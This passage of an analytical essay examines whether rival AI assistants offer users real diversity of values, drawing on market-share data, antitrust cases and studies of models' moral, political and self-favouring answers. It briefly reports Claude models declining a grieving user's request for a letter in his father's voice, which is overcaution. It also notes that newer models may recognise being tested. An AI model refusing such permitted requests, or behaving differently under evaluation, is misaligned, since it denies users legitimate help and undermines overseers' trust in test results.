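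No public figures show how much of that time people spend on advice, but the share probably differs between assistants. *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses, while Anthropic's Claude has the edge* (Nolan, 2025) covers two usage studies in which ChatGPT led in personal use and Claude in business. If, hypothetically, advice took up 10% of the time people spend on ChatGPT and Gemini but 4% on Claude, ChatGPT would supply 75% of the three assistants' advice and Claude under 4%.

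The choice of measure affects estimates of how far rivals' slants could cancel out. Suppose ChatGPT nudged its users towards one choice and every other assistant nudged equally hard the other way. If ChatGPT gave 46.4% of the advice, the two effects would nearly cancel across the population. If it gave 81.4%, the net effect would still be about 63% (81.4 minus 18.6) as large as if ChatGPT were a monopolist.

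### Many apps, few models

The apps people use are one layer of this market. Each app runs on a model, and developers train and run these models on specialised chips, often in data centres they rent from cloud companies.

Fewer companies build AI models than build apps that run on them. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the models that other companies rent. In the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, nine out of ten companies were built around AI, and nearly all of those depended on these three developers.

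If ten advice apps each had a tenth of the users, their HHI would be 1,000, which looks competitive. But if six of them ran on OpenAI's models, three on Google's and one on Anthropic's, the HHI calculated by model developer would be 4,600. The woman with the ailing father could consult a church's app and then a trade union's, and get the same model's ranking of duty and career from both.

The makers of these apps have some control. They can give the model written instructions or train it further. A church, for example, could tell its app to begin with what children owe their parents. But few instructions will cover every choice a user might ask about, and the model's own tendencies will shape the remaining answers. Microsoft's Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models at first, though Microsoft has since combined them with others, according to *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white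 paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. The index still treats ChatGPT and Copilot as separate suppliers.

Suppliers of chips and cloud computing have power over who can train a model, though they don't decide what an assistant says about topics such as fathers or pensions. Italy's competition authority has said that developers need computing power, data, specialist staff and capital. Large technology companies control many of these. Google is active at every layer, from designing chips to putting Gemini on phones.

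### Control of access to users

A rival's assistant is little use as an alternative if people rarely come across it. About 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, Google's phone operating system, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's and 61% of Claude's, according to Sensor Tower's Seema Shah in Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*. In India, where more than 90% of smartphones run Android, Gemini's share of users is about four percentage points higher than it is globally. Placement on Android can't fully explain Gemini's popularity, because it was also the second most downloaded assistant on Apple's phones between January and May 2026, where Google has no such advantage.

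When an assistant comes preinstalled as the default, a large audience is weaker evidence that people approve of its advice. Someone who uses Gemini because it came with their phone has not chosen it over other assistants.

Courts and regulators have dealt with defaults before. The European Commission found that when Google made phone manufacturers preinstall its search app and browser, users had less reason to download a rival's. In the United States, a federal court held that Google had used unlawful distribution agreements to secure its position as the default search engine. The court's September 2025 remedy order bars Google from exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome or the Gemini AI app. Google may still pay for placement if the deal doesn't shut out rivals. The Commission is also working out how Google must give other companies' AI services the same access to Android features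 that its own services have.

Meta's control of WhatsApp has led to a sharper dispute. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority opened an investigation into Meta's decision to build Meta AI into WhatsApp's search bar, where users could not remove it. In October Meta changed its terms for businesses to forbid companies whose main product is a chatbot from offering it through WhatsApp's business service. A shop can still use AI to answer its customers. Meta argues that the service exists for businesses to talk to customers, and that supporting general chatbots would take substantial resources.

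The Italian authority responded with interim measures, orders that apply while a case is open, and the European Commission and Brazil's competition authority opened their own inquiries. The Commission then imposed interim measures in the first half of 2026. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* describes this as the Commission's first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI. The dispute matters less to OpenAI, which can reach people through its own app, than to small providers such as Luzia and Zapia, which have no comparable channel. A newcomer with unusual values would probably lack one too.

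Model developers can also cut off the companies that build on their models. In mid-2025 Anthropic ended direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's co-founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival was likely to buy. Cursor, another coding tool, lets its users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, has since bought Cursor, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models.

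Coding tools seldom give moral advice, but an app for family or medical decisions would be just as exposed to developers withdrawing their models. Cursor's design also makes exit very easy, since a user who dislikes one model's answer can pick another from a menu without leaving the app. Each developer that withdraws removes an option from that menu. Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws to stop model suppliers from discriminating against customers that compete with them, as earlier laws did for railways and telephone companies. The European Commission recently decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how large platforms treat rivals, to generative AI services.

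### How secure the leaders are

Market shares at a single date can hide how quickly a market is changing. In December 2024, ChatGPT had 65.3% of users and Gemini had 18.2%, by Sensor Tower's measure. Those two shares alone contribute about 4,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration, so the index fell by at least 1,500 points in the seventeen months to May 2026. In the last five months of that period, Claude grew from 60 million to 245 million monthly users, helped by a protest against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War.

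Rankings below first place change even faster. According to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Claude's share of daily users of assistant apps in the United States rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then fell to 14.4% in August. Meta AI overtook the Gemini app in August to take second place. Copilot lost 84% of its daily app users between March and July, which suggests that Microsoft's reach among office workers isn't enough to keep people using its assistant on their phones.

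*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* uses this sort of movement to argue against treating assistants like earlier digital platforms. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, while a user of Claude gains little from the next person who signs up. Established companies had far more data than OpenAI or Anthropic, but both still became leaders. On this view, investment and new entry are better evidence of competition than market shares are.

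ChatGPT lost share mainly because other assistants grew faster, while its own use kept rising. According to Graphite, worldwide sessions with ChatGPT rose 24% in the year to September 2026, and ChatGPT accounted for 58.9% of all sessions added. Its share has also partly recovered. It fell from 77.6% to 53.7% of web visits in the year to April 2026, then rose to 56.4% by September. Statcounter and BrightEdge also recorded a rise after April.

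BrightEdge credits that recovery to product improvements. Sam Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, and moved staff from projects such as advertising to work on ChatGPT's speed and reliability. In the spring, BrightEdge observed, people switched readily to whichever assistant had the most advanced model. This is good evidence that competition pushes developers to improve products that fall behind technically, but much weaker evidence that it limits slant, which is harder to notice than a slow or wrong answer.

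### Whether training costs favour few suppliers

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that building a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At $500 million, training costs $50 per user for a developer with 10 million users and 50 cents per user for one with a billion. The bigger developer can charge less or spend the difference on a better model. Answering each question also costs money, so the advantage of size is smaller than for ordinary software.

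The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examined this cost structure in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They described competition among the leading developers as fierce, but found economies of scale and scope that could make the market more concentrated. They also worried that the market might tip towards a single supplier.

Growth in demand won't necessarily make room for more developers. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when firms compete by spending on quality, a larger market can lead them to spend more. Suppose, as an invented example, that assistants earn $40 billion a year beyond the cost of answering questions, and keeping up with the best models costs each developer $5 billion. The market then has room for at most eight developers. If earnings rise to $400 billion but the cost of keeping up rises to $80 billion, it has room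 for at most five. The real outcome depends on whether earnings or the cost of keeping up grows faster. So far investors have funded several developers at once, and prices for a given level of capability have fallen quickly, which would be surprising if one supplier already controlled the market.

Open-weight models are the main way around this concentration. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That delay would matter little to someone asking about her father. An app maker that runs its own copy of such a model doesn't need a developer's continued permission, and can change the model's values without paying to train one from scratch. But the copy keeps the values its original developer gave it unless someone changes them. Users must also find the app. DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, had just over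 3% of users in Sensor Tower's May figures, although that count misses people who use its models through other companies' products.

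## Whether rival assistants hold different values

The competition argument also depends on rival assistants holding different values. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their results seem to conflict. One study found that ten models made almost indistinguishable choices across thousands of dilemmas, while another found that models' responses differed sharply on tens of thousands of requests. Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things.

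### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers the most striking evidence that rival assistants hold similar values. It collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, covering work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 then wrote possible actions for each request, each expressing one of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as self-direction, security, tradition or benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models answered the resulting 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each of which offered four actions expressing four different values.

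The researchers calculated how often each model chose each of ten values, then correlated these frequencies between models. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of frequencies rise and fall together exactly. Every pair of models had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered a shorter version, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

This measure could easily have missed differences, because it compares totals. Suppose there are 100 dilemmas about ailing parents and 100 about siblings in debt. One model recommends family duty in every parent case and the user's own plans in every sibling case, and another model does the reverse. They disagree in all 200 dilemmas, but each has chosen duty 100 times and the user's plans 100 times, so their correlation is 1. Huang and colleagues also found the models alike within each of the five topics, which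 rules out large differences that cancel out across topics. But parents and siblings both fall under relationships, so the differences in this example would still cancel out. A stricter test would count how often two models choose the same action in the same dilemma.

The human results give another reason for doubt, because the participants' average profile correlated with the models' average at 0.99 even though the participants often disagreed with one another. So advisers can think differently and still produce a correlation of 0.99.

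One possible explanation is that some of the actions were better advice. In a sample question, a separated mother objects that her son's father is taking the boy to meet his new partner without consulting her. She can insist on her position as a parent, propose a meeting to revisit what they agreed, focus on the fun her son will have, or remind the father of family traditions. Most sensible advisers would suggest the meeting, whatever their values. If the most sensible action is usually the one written for a particular value, every adviser's totals will favour that value.

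The contrast with individual people is also partly noise. Each participant answered about 107 questions, which by the paper's calculation gives a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points on how often a person chooses a value when it is offered. For a model that answered all 15,000 questions, the margin is about 1 point. Two people with identical values would therefore have a measured correlation below 1. But noise probably can't explain a correlation of −0.79, so people do seem to differ more than the models, though by less than the measured gap.

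The ten models also completed a standard values questionnaire, and Gemini's answers correlated with the others' at only 0.70 on average. But the models' questionnaire answers correlated only weakly (0.32) with their choices in the dilemmas, so Gemini's unusual answers are poor evidence of the advice it would give.

### A narrower range of reasons

An assistant's reasons may influence a user more than its verdict, and models give a narrower range of reasons than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A model reworded each dilemma so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it from their training data. Forum members had supplied 51,776 judgments with written reasons, and the researchers asked ten models for matching numbers.

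When all the reasons were sorted into 60 values, the models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they cited, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appear on both lists, so the models' main values were familiar ones. But the models relied much more heavily on a few of them, especially autonomy, which made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

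These percentages pool the models' answers, so they don't show whether Claude and GPT cite different values. They do limit how much the models can differ. The other 50 values account for 18.4% of the pooled mentions, so if all ten models contributed equally, at most three could have drawn more than half of their mentions from those 50.

Some of the gap arises because a few models are being compared with a large crowd, and no single forum member cites 60 values. But competition among assistants is supposed to give users the variety of a crowd. A person who posts a dilemma on the forum hears from people with many different priorities, but is likely to hear about autonomy repeatedly when consulting ten assistants.

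The models' verdicts were close to people's when people largely agreed. When people were evenly split, even the best models often settled on one answer, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Across all the dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best single models differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points. A panel that drew its verdicts from all ten models reduced the difference only to 22 points. If the models had erred in different directions, mixing them should have reduced it much more. This is discouraging for the theory of competing developers, which depends on a mixture of models coming close to what the user wants. However, the theory allows the models to be mixed with the best possible weights, while this panel chose its members at random.

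### Similar answers to creative requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, including one for a metaphor about time. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases.

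Those scores are well above the 0.1 to 0.2 found for random pairs of answers to different requests, but such pairs don't share a subject. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) proposed a harder comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using responses from the original study, they measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, which they took as the original paper's threshold for convergence. The lower end of the range for rival models is therefore about what two answers to the same request would score if they used different ideas.

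The re-analysis didn't account for all of the similarity between answers. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, although that comparison used answers from the same model rather than from rivals. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 other models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

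A river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Testing this would require human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of it. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim that models are diverse.

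Both papers provide only indirect evidence about values, because two assistants could both describe time as a river and still disagree about what a daughter owes her father.

### Requests built to divide the models

The best evidence of difference comes from a study designed to find disagreement, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had models write more than 300,000 requests that forced a trade-off between the two values in a pair. In many of the requests, the user already leaned strongly one way. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and each answer was then scored from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it).

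On more than 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so this threshold is easy to meet. On more than 70,000, or roughly 23%, most of the models diverged substantially. The requests were designed to divide the models, but about three-quarters of them did not produce broad disagreement.

The developers' models expressed different values on the most divisive requests. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models expressed efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini expressed emotional depth. One user, grieving on their late father's birthday, asked for a letter in his voice, with his nicknames and favourite sayings. Unlike the other models, three Claude models declined to write as the father and offered sympathy instead, so a user who wanted that letter had a good reason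 to try a rival.

Models did not separate clearly by company on some other values, such as "personal growth and wellbeing" and "social equity and justice". The first is close to what is at stake for the woman deciding whether to leave her job to care for her father. Models from the same company also disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found more than 26,000 requests that sharply divided OpenAI's five models, and more than 9,000 that divided Claude 4 Opus from Claude 4 Sonnet. A user might therefore get a different ordering of values after upgrading to a new model from the same company.

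Models from different developers can also differ from one another while most of them lean the same way. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares the moral judgments of 21 models from six developers with those of a representative sample of Americans. It uses a test that psychologists designed for people, made up of 116 short scenes, most of which show someone violating one of six moral "foundations": care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In another, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. The models rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4.

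In Kirgis's study, models from the same developer tended to cluster, with most of OpenAI's forming a distinct group. Compared with the American sample, models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. Larger and more capable models were generally further from the human average than smaller ones, while models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were nearer to it. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on a small set of scenes and one human sample.

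### Political questions

Zhang and colleagues report that when a user demanded to know which US presidential candidate to vote for, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris, both Democrats.

A large study of political answers also found that models differ but share a common lean. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers to 200 questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit posts, and some were neutral while others were heavily loaded. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

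| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to take the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to take the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

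Every model's default answers except Grok's pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's were nearly balanced overall but varied widely by issue. They pleased liberals more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. The other models also varied by issue, and most models' default answers on school vouchers and hate speech pleased conservatives more.

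Grok's balance came from lower approval among liberals, not higher approval among conservatives. On these averages, a conservative who disliked GPT's answers would gain nothing by switching to Grok, 0.04 by switching to Claude, and 0.14 by telling GPT to take the conservative side. Mill's comparison of a warehouse of coats with a tailor applies here, because altering one assistant on request served these users better than choosing among the defaults. But a user has to suspect that an assistant leans to one side before asking it to change.

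Approval measures a model's values only indirectly, since people may also like an answer because it is clear or short. The study is still useful for the competition argument because it measures whether people who disagree with one assistant would prefer another.

Political differences between models may partly reflect their creators' views. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a finding by Buyl and colleagues that models' political behaviour partly matches their creators' ideology. If so, competition supplies as much political variety as exists among developers, and a market of like-minded developers would supply little.

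### Questions about the developer

Differences between rival assistants are most useful when the subject is one of the developers. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories, each of which reflected badly on one of those companies. They used 25 prompts to ask about the stories, for example whether a user should change how they deal with the company. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers adjusted for how bad each story was and how favourable each model's answers tended to be, then checked whether each company's models gave unusually favourable answers about their own maker.

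On Finke and Casper's scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about every other. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

These scores are small, but no usable model would come close to 1. For each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. That may be a real improvement, or the newer models may have been better at recognising that they were being tested.

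Grok is biased towards xAI and Claude towards Anthropic, so someone asking about an xAI scandal can get a less partial answer from Claude, and someone asking about an Anthropic scandal can get one from Grok.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference between the studies' findings comes from their choice of questions. Suppose two models give the same advice in 95 of 100 ordinary dilemmas. A study of all 100 will report 95% agreement, while a study of only the other five will report none. Huang and colleagues sampled everyday requests for advice. Zhang and colleagues wrote requests to force a conflict between values, then compared the models' values on the requests that had divided them most. The Zhang results show that the models have different characters, but not how often an ordinary user would notice a difference.

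How different the models' values appear also depends on the statistical method. If model A rates violations of care, fairness and loyalty at 3.5, 3.3 and 1.5, and model B rates them at 3.4, 3.4 and 1.2, their profiles correlate at more than 0.99, because both rate loyalty far below the other two. Subtracting the average of the two models from each leaves A with +0.05, −0.05 and +0.15, and B with exactly the opposite, so their correlation becomes −1. Kirgis's map of the developers used a method of this second kind, which removes what the models have in common before plotting them. Such a method can reveal clusters even when the models are very alike, while correlating whole profiles can hide real differences.

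A further complication is that the OpenAI model Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, while Stray and colleagues tested GPT-5.4. Developers change their models often enough that a difference between two assistants may not last.

### How many advisers five assistants are worth

Statisticians have a simple way to express what likeness costs someone who seeks several opinions. Suppose a user puts a question to n assistants and averages their answers. Each answer misses the one she would endorse on reflection by a random error with variance σ², and any two assistants' errors have correlation r. The variance of the averaged error is then

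σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If she consulted m assistants whose errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five assistants whose errors have an average correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers (5/4.2). Adding more hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.25. If the correlation fell to 0.2, the same five would be equivalent to 2.8. Two assistants with unrelated errors are better than a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.8. When biases are opposed, the correlation is negative. For the two drug companies it is −1, so the denominator is zero and their errors cancel completely.

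The formula assumes that all the assistants make errors of the same size, that the errors of every pair are equally correlated and that the user gives each answer equal weight. It also requires the correlation between errors, which most of these studies didn't measure. Huang and colleagues' 0.99 shouldn't be used for this, because two assistants that both gave excellent advice would also have similar value profiles. The similarity scores from *Artificial Hivemind* shouldn't be used either.

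The formula also does not cover a bias that every assistant shares, because it assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If all five assistants undervalue loyalty by the same amount, averaging their answers does not reduce that bias, as with the shared bias towards prescribing drugs in the formal model.

If the ten models in Russo and colleagues' panel had been equally accurate and their errors unrelated, mixing them should have cut the 25-point difference from human judgments to about 8 points (25/√10). The difference fell to 22 points, so the panel was roughly equivalent to 1.3 independent models. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate compares the panel with its best members, and most of the others were less accurate.

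However, people rarely average advice. One consideration that the first assistant left out may be enough to change a user's mind, so a second opinion that includes one can be worth more than the formula suggests.

### Where users have a real choice

Users have real alternatives when assistants differ in what they will do. One developer's model may carry out a request that another's refuses or lectures about. Users also have a choice when they ask about an AI company, since a rival's assistant is unlikely to have the same bias toward that company. Grok's default answers differ from other assistants' on some political issues, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy, but lean the same way on others.

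Users have much less choice in everyday moral advice. By default, the major assistants rely on autonomy, care and well-being, and most give loyalty, authority and tradition less weight than many people do. Users who share those priorities can choose among several assistants, but someone who believes that family loyalty or a parent's authority should usually settle the matter has few major assistants to turn to and may find little difference between them.

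None of these studies tested rival assistants on the case of the woman and her father. Their results suggest that most assistants would treat the decision as hers and consider her father's needs alongside her own well-being. Few would, by default, start from what a daughter owes her father and ask her to justify refusing.

A user who wants an answer based on different values could probably get it by asking her current assistant. When Huang and colleagues told four models which value to look for, the models picked the matching action in 88.7% of questions. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held that value. Gemini dropped the most, by 3.9 percentage points on average. So one assistant can express a wider range of values than several rivals do by default, but only for users who already know which values they want it to apply.

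## Why training makes assistants alike and what keeps them apart

An assistant's default values come from its training. They don't reflect ignorance of other values, since the assistant can usually answer from a Confucian or a feminist standpoint if a user asks it to. Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers to users' requests. In preference training, the developer adjusts it towards answers that people, or other models, rate more highly. Rival assistants can become more alike at any of these stages.

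### Pretraining on much the same web

Stefan Baack's study for the Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that at least 30 of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 used versions of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Developers filter the archive in their own ways and add books, code and other material, but their models still learn from many of the same pages.

Despite this overlap, the models still have different leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models by measuring how probable each model made every possible one-word reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" was more typical of Llama and "Love" was more typical of Gemma. Even before fine-tuning, a small Llama model also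 ranked words about individual achievement higher than a small Gemma model did, while the Gemma model ranked words about relationships higher. One-word replies are very different from advice about an ailing father, but these results suggest that developers' choices in pretraining can give their models different leanings.

### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's stated opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models on two public collections of example answers and tested them during training with 550 questions on 11 contested topics. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, made a small Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration, and the model reached that level in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a collection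 of model-written examples, barely changed the same Llama model's neutrality but made it 15 points more likely to support immigration.

The models had picked up the leanings of their training examples. On the tested topics, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The collections' makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular ethics in mind. Both collections came from OpenAI's models, yet they pushed Llama in different directions. So a developer that trains on a rival's answers won't necessarily reproduce the rival's values, because the result depends on which answers it uses.

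### Learning from rivals

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but some also distil their competitors' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, then accused six Chinese companies of extracting outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

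In a later report, Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic alleges that Alibaba recorded Claude's reasoning and used it in the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect on models' stances in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, although examples about code or mathematics would carry few of Claude's views on family life. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model. If this is true, those customers received Claude's replies even though they had chosen a competing model.

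American developers also train on the output of other companies' models. Tom's Hardware relays a South China Morning Post claim that the US company Thinking Machines used several models, including Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. One of Claude's habits could therefore reach an American model whose developer had never used Claude.

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of distillation in how 18 models use software tools. A model that cancels a flight has to use the cancellation tool, but it can choose whether to look up the reservation first. Kimi K2 in its reasoning mode matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on optional steps like this 82.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and 71.3% for GPT-5. In a controlled experiment, distillation made a model's tool habits more like its teacher's and less like those of another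 model. A close match doesn't prove that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, copied Claude, and tool habits reveal little about a model's values. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found signs of heavy distillation in most of the models it tested, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. The signs were weaker in models that had gone through later training, so a developer may be able to undo some of the resemblance.

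### How the minority's answer disappears

Preference training usually begins with people comparing pairs of answers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that about 40 contractors did this work and agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Several leading developers have hired raters through the same suppliers, such as Scale AI and Surge AI. The developer uses the raters' choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, and then trains the assistant to score well with it. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, this method fits the assistant to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise.

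Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that puts the woman's job first, and 40% prefer one that puts her father first. If the assistant gives the job answer with probability p, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers its answer to the alternative is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

An assistant that copied the raters' split would put the job first 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and please 52% of them, while one that always put the job first would please 60%. Training for the highest approval therefore leads to p = 1, so the assistant never gives the answer that 40% of raters wanted.

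A rival whose raters split 51 to 49, or 90 to 10, would get the same answer, so differences between two developers' raters matter only if they reverse the majority. If every developer hired 100 raters at random from the original population, fewer than 2% of developers would get a majority for the father.

In practice, developers limit how far preference training can move a model from its starting point. In the standard formula, which Christian and colleagues set out, an answer's probability after training is proportional to

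(its probability before training) × exp(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. Under the usual statistical model of comparisons, a 60–40 split gives the job answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5 to the power β. The table shows how often two rival models would put the job first after training, if one did so half the time beforehand and the other a fifth of the time.

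| Strength of training (β) | Model that started at 50% | Model that started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

With gentle training the rivals stay far apart, but with hard training they nearly agree.

Reward models can differ even when they are trained on the same ratings. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. The Llama version scored words about achievement relatively higher, and the Gemma version scored words about relationships relatively higher. Training on about 100,000 comparisons removed most of this gap, but the same number did not close the gap between Qwen and either of the others. The difference is one of degree, since even the Llama-based reward models in public use had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-scoring words.

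### Answers that raters never see

Preference training barely changed the stances that Bhatia and colleagues measured, because the paired answers in two popular public datasets differed mainly in length, tone and style. When the researchers trained on 9,453 new pairs with opposed stances, a common method called direct preference optimisation made a small Llama model 53 points more likely to support immigration. An older method, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, hardly changed the model's stance. So the majority's values can win only if raters see answers that express different values.

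*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers selected to reflect opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones. Their choices varied widely in every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers consistently favoured secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

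Developers often collect preferences by drawing several answers from a model and asking a rater to pick the best. When the models in this study generated four answers, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. In the paper's example, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that mentions their faith, but raters can't choose one if the model never produces it. This excludes a minority's preferences before any averaging starts, and it can exclude a majority's too.

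### Shared tests and shared risks

Developers also compete on the same benchmarks, which are standard tests used to rank models. On the leaderboard Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Every developer that wants a high ranking has to please the same voters, which repeats the 60–40 problem across the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of this ranking, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4.

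Legal and reputational risks give developers another reason to behave alike. In August 2025, 44 US attorneys general sent a dozen AI companies the same letter, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for harm to children. Companies facing the same prosecutors and press coverage have reason to adopt similar refusals and safeguards. It is hard to measure how much of the similarity in everyday moral advice comes from such pressure, because developers change their models for many reasons at once.

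### Whether harmlessness leans left

Many studies report that assistants lean left. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that this follows from developers' aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are also central concerns of progressive ethics. Honesty means following the scientific evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject. Developers' training rules also leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more than liberals do. Hagendorff concludes that the lean is unavoidable and that calling it a bias misunderstands alignment. If he is right, every developer with these aims will produce a similar slant, and only one that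 relaxes those aims can offer a real alternative.

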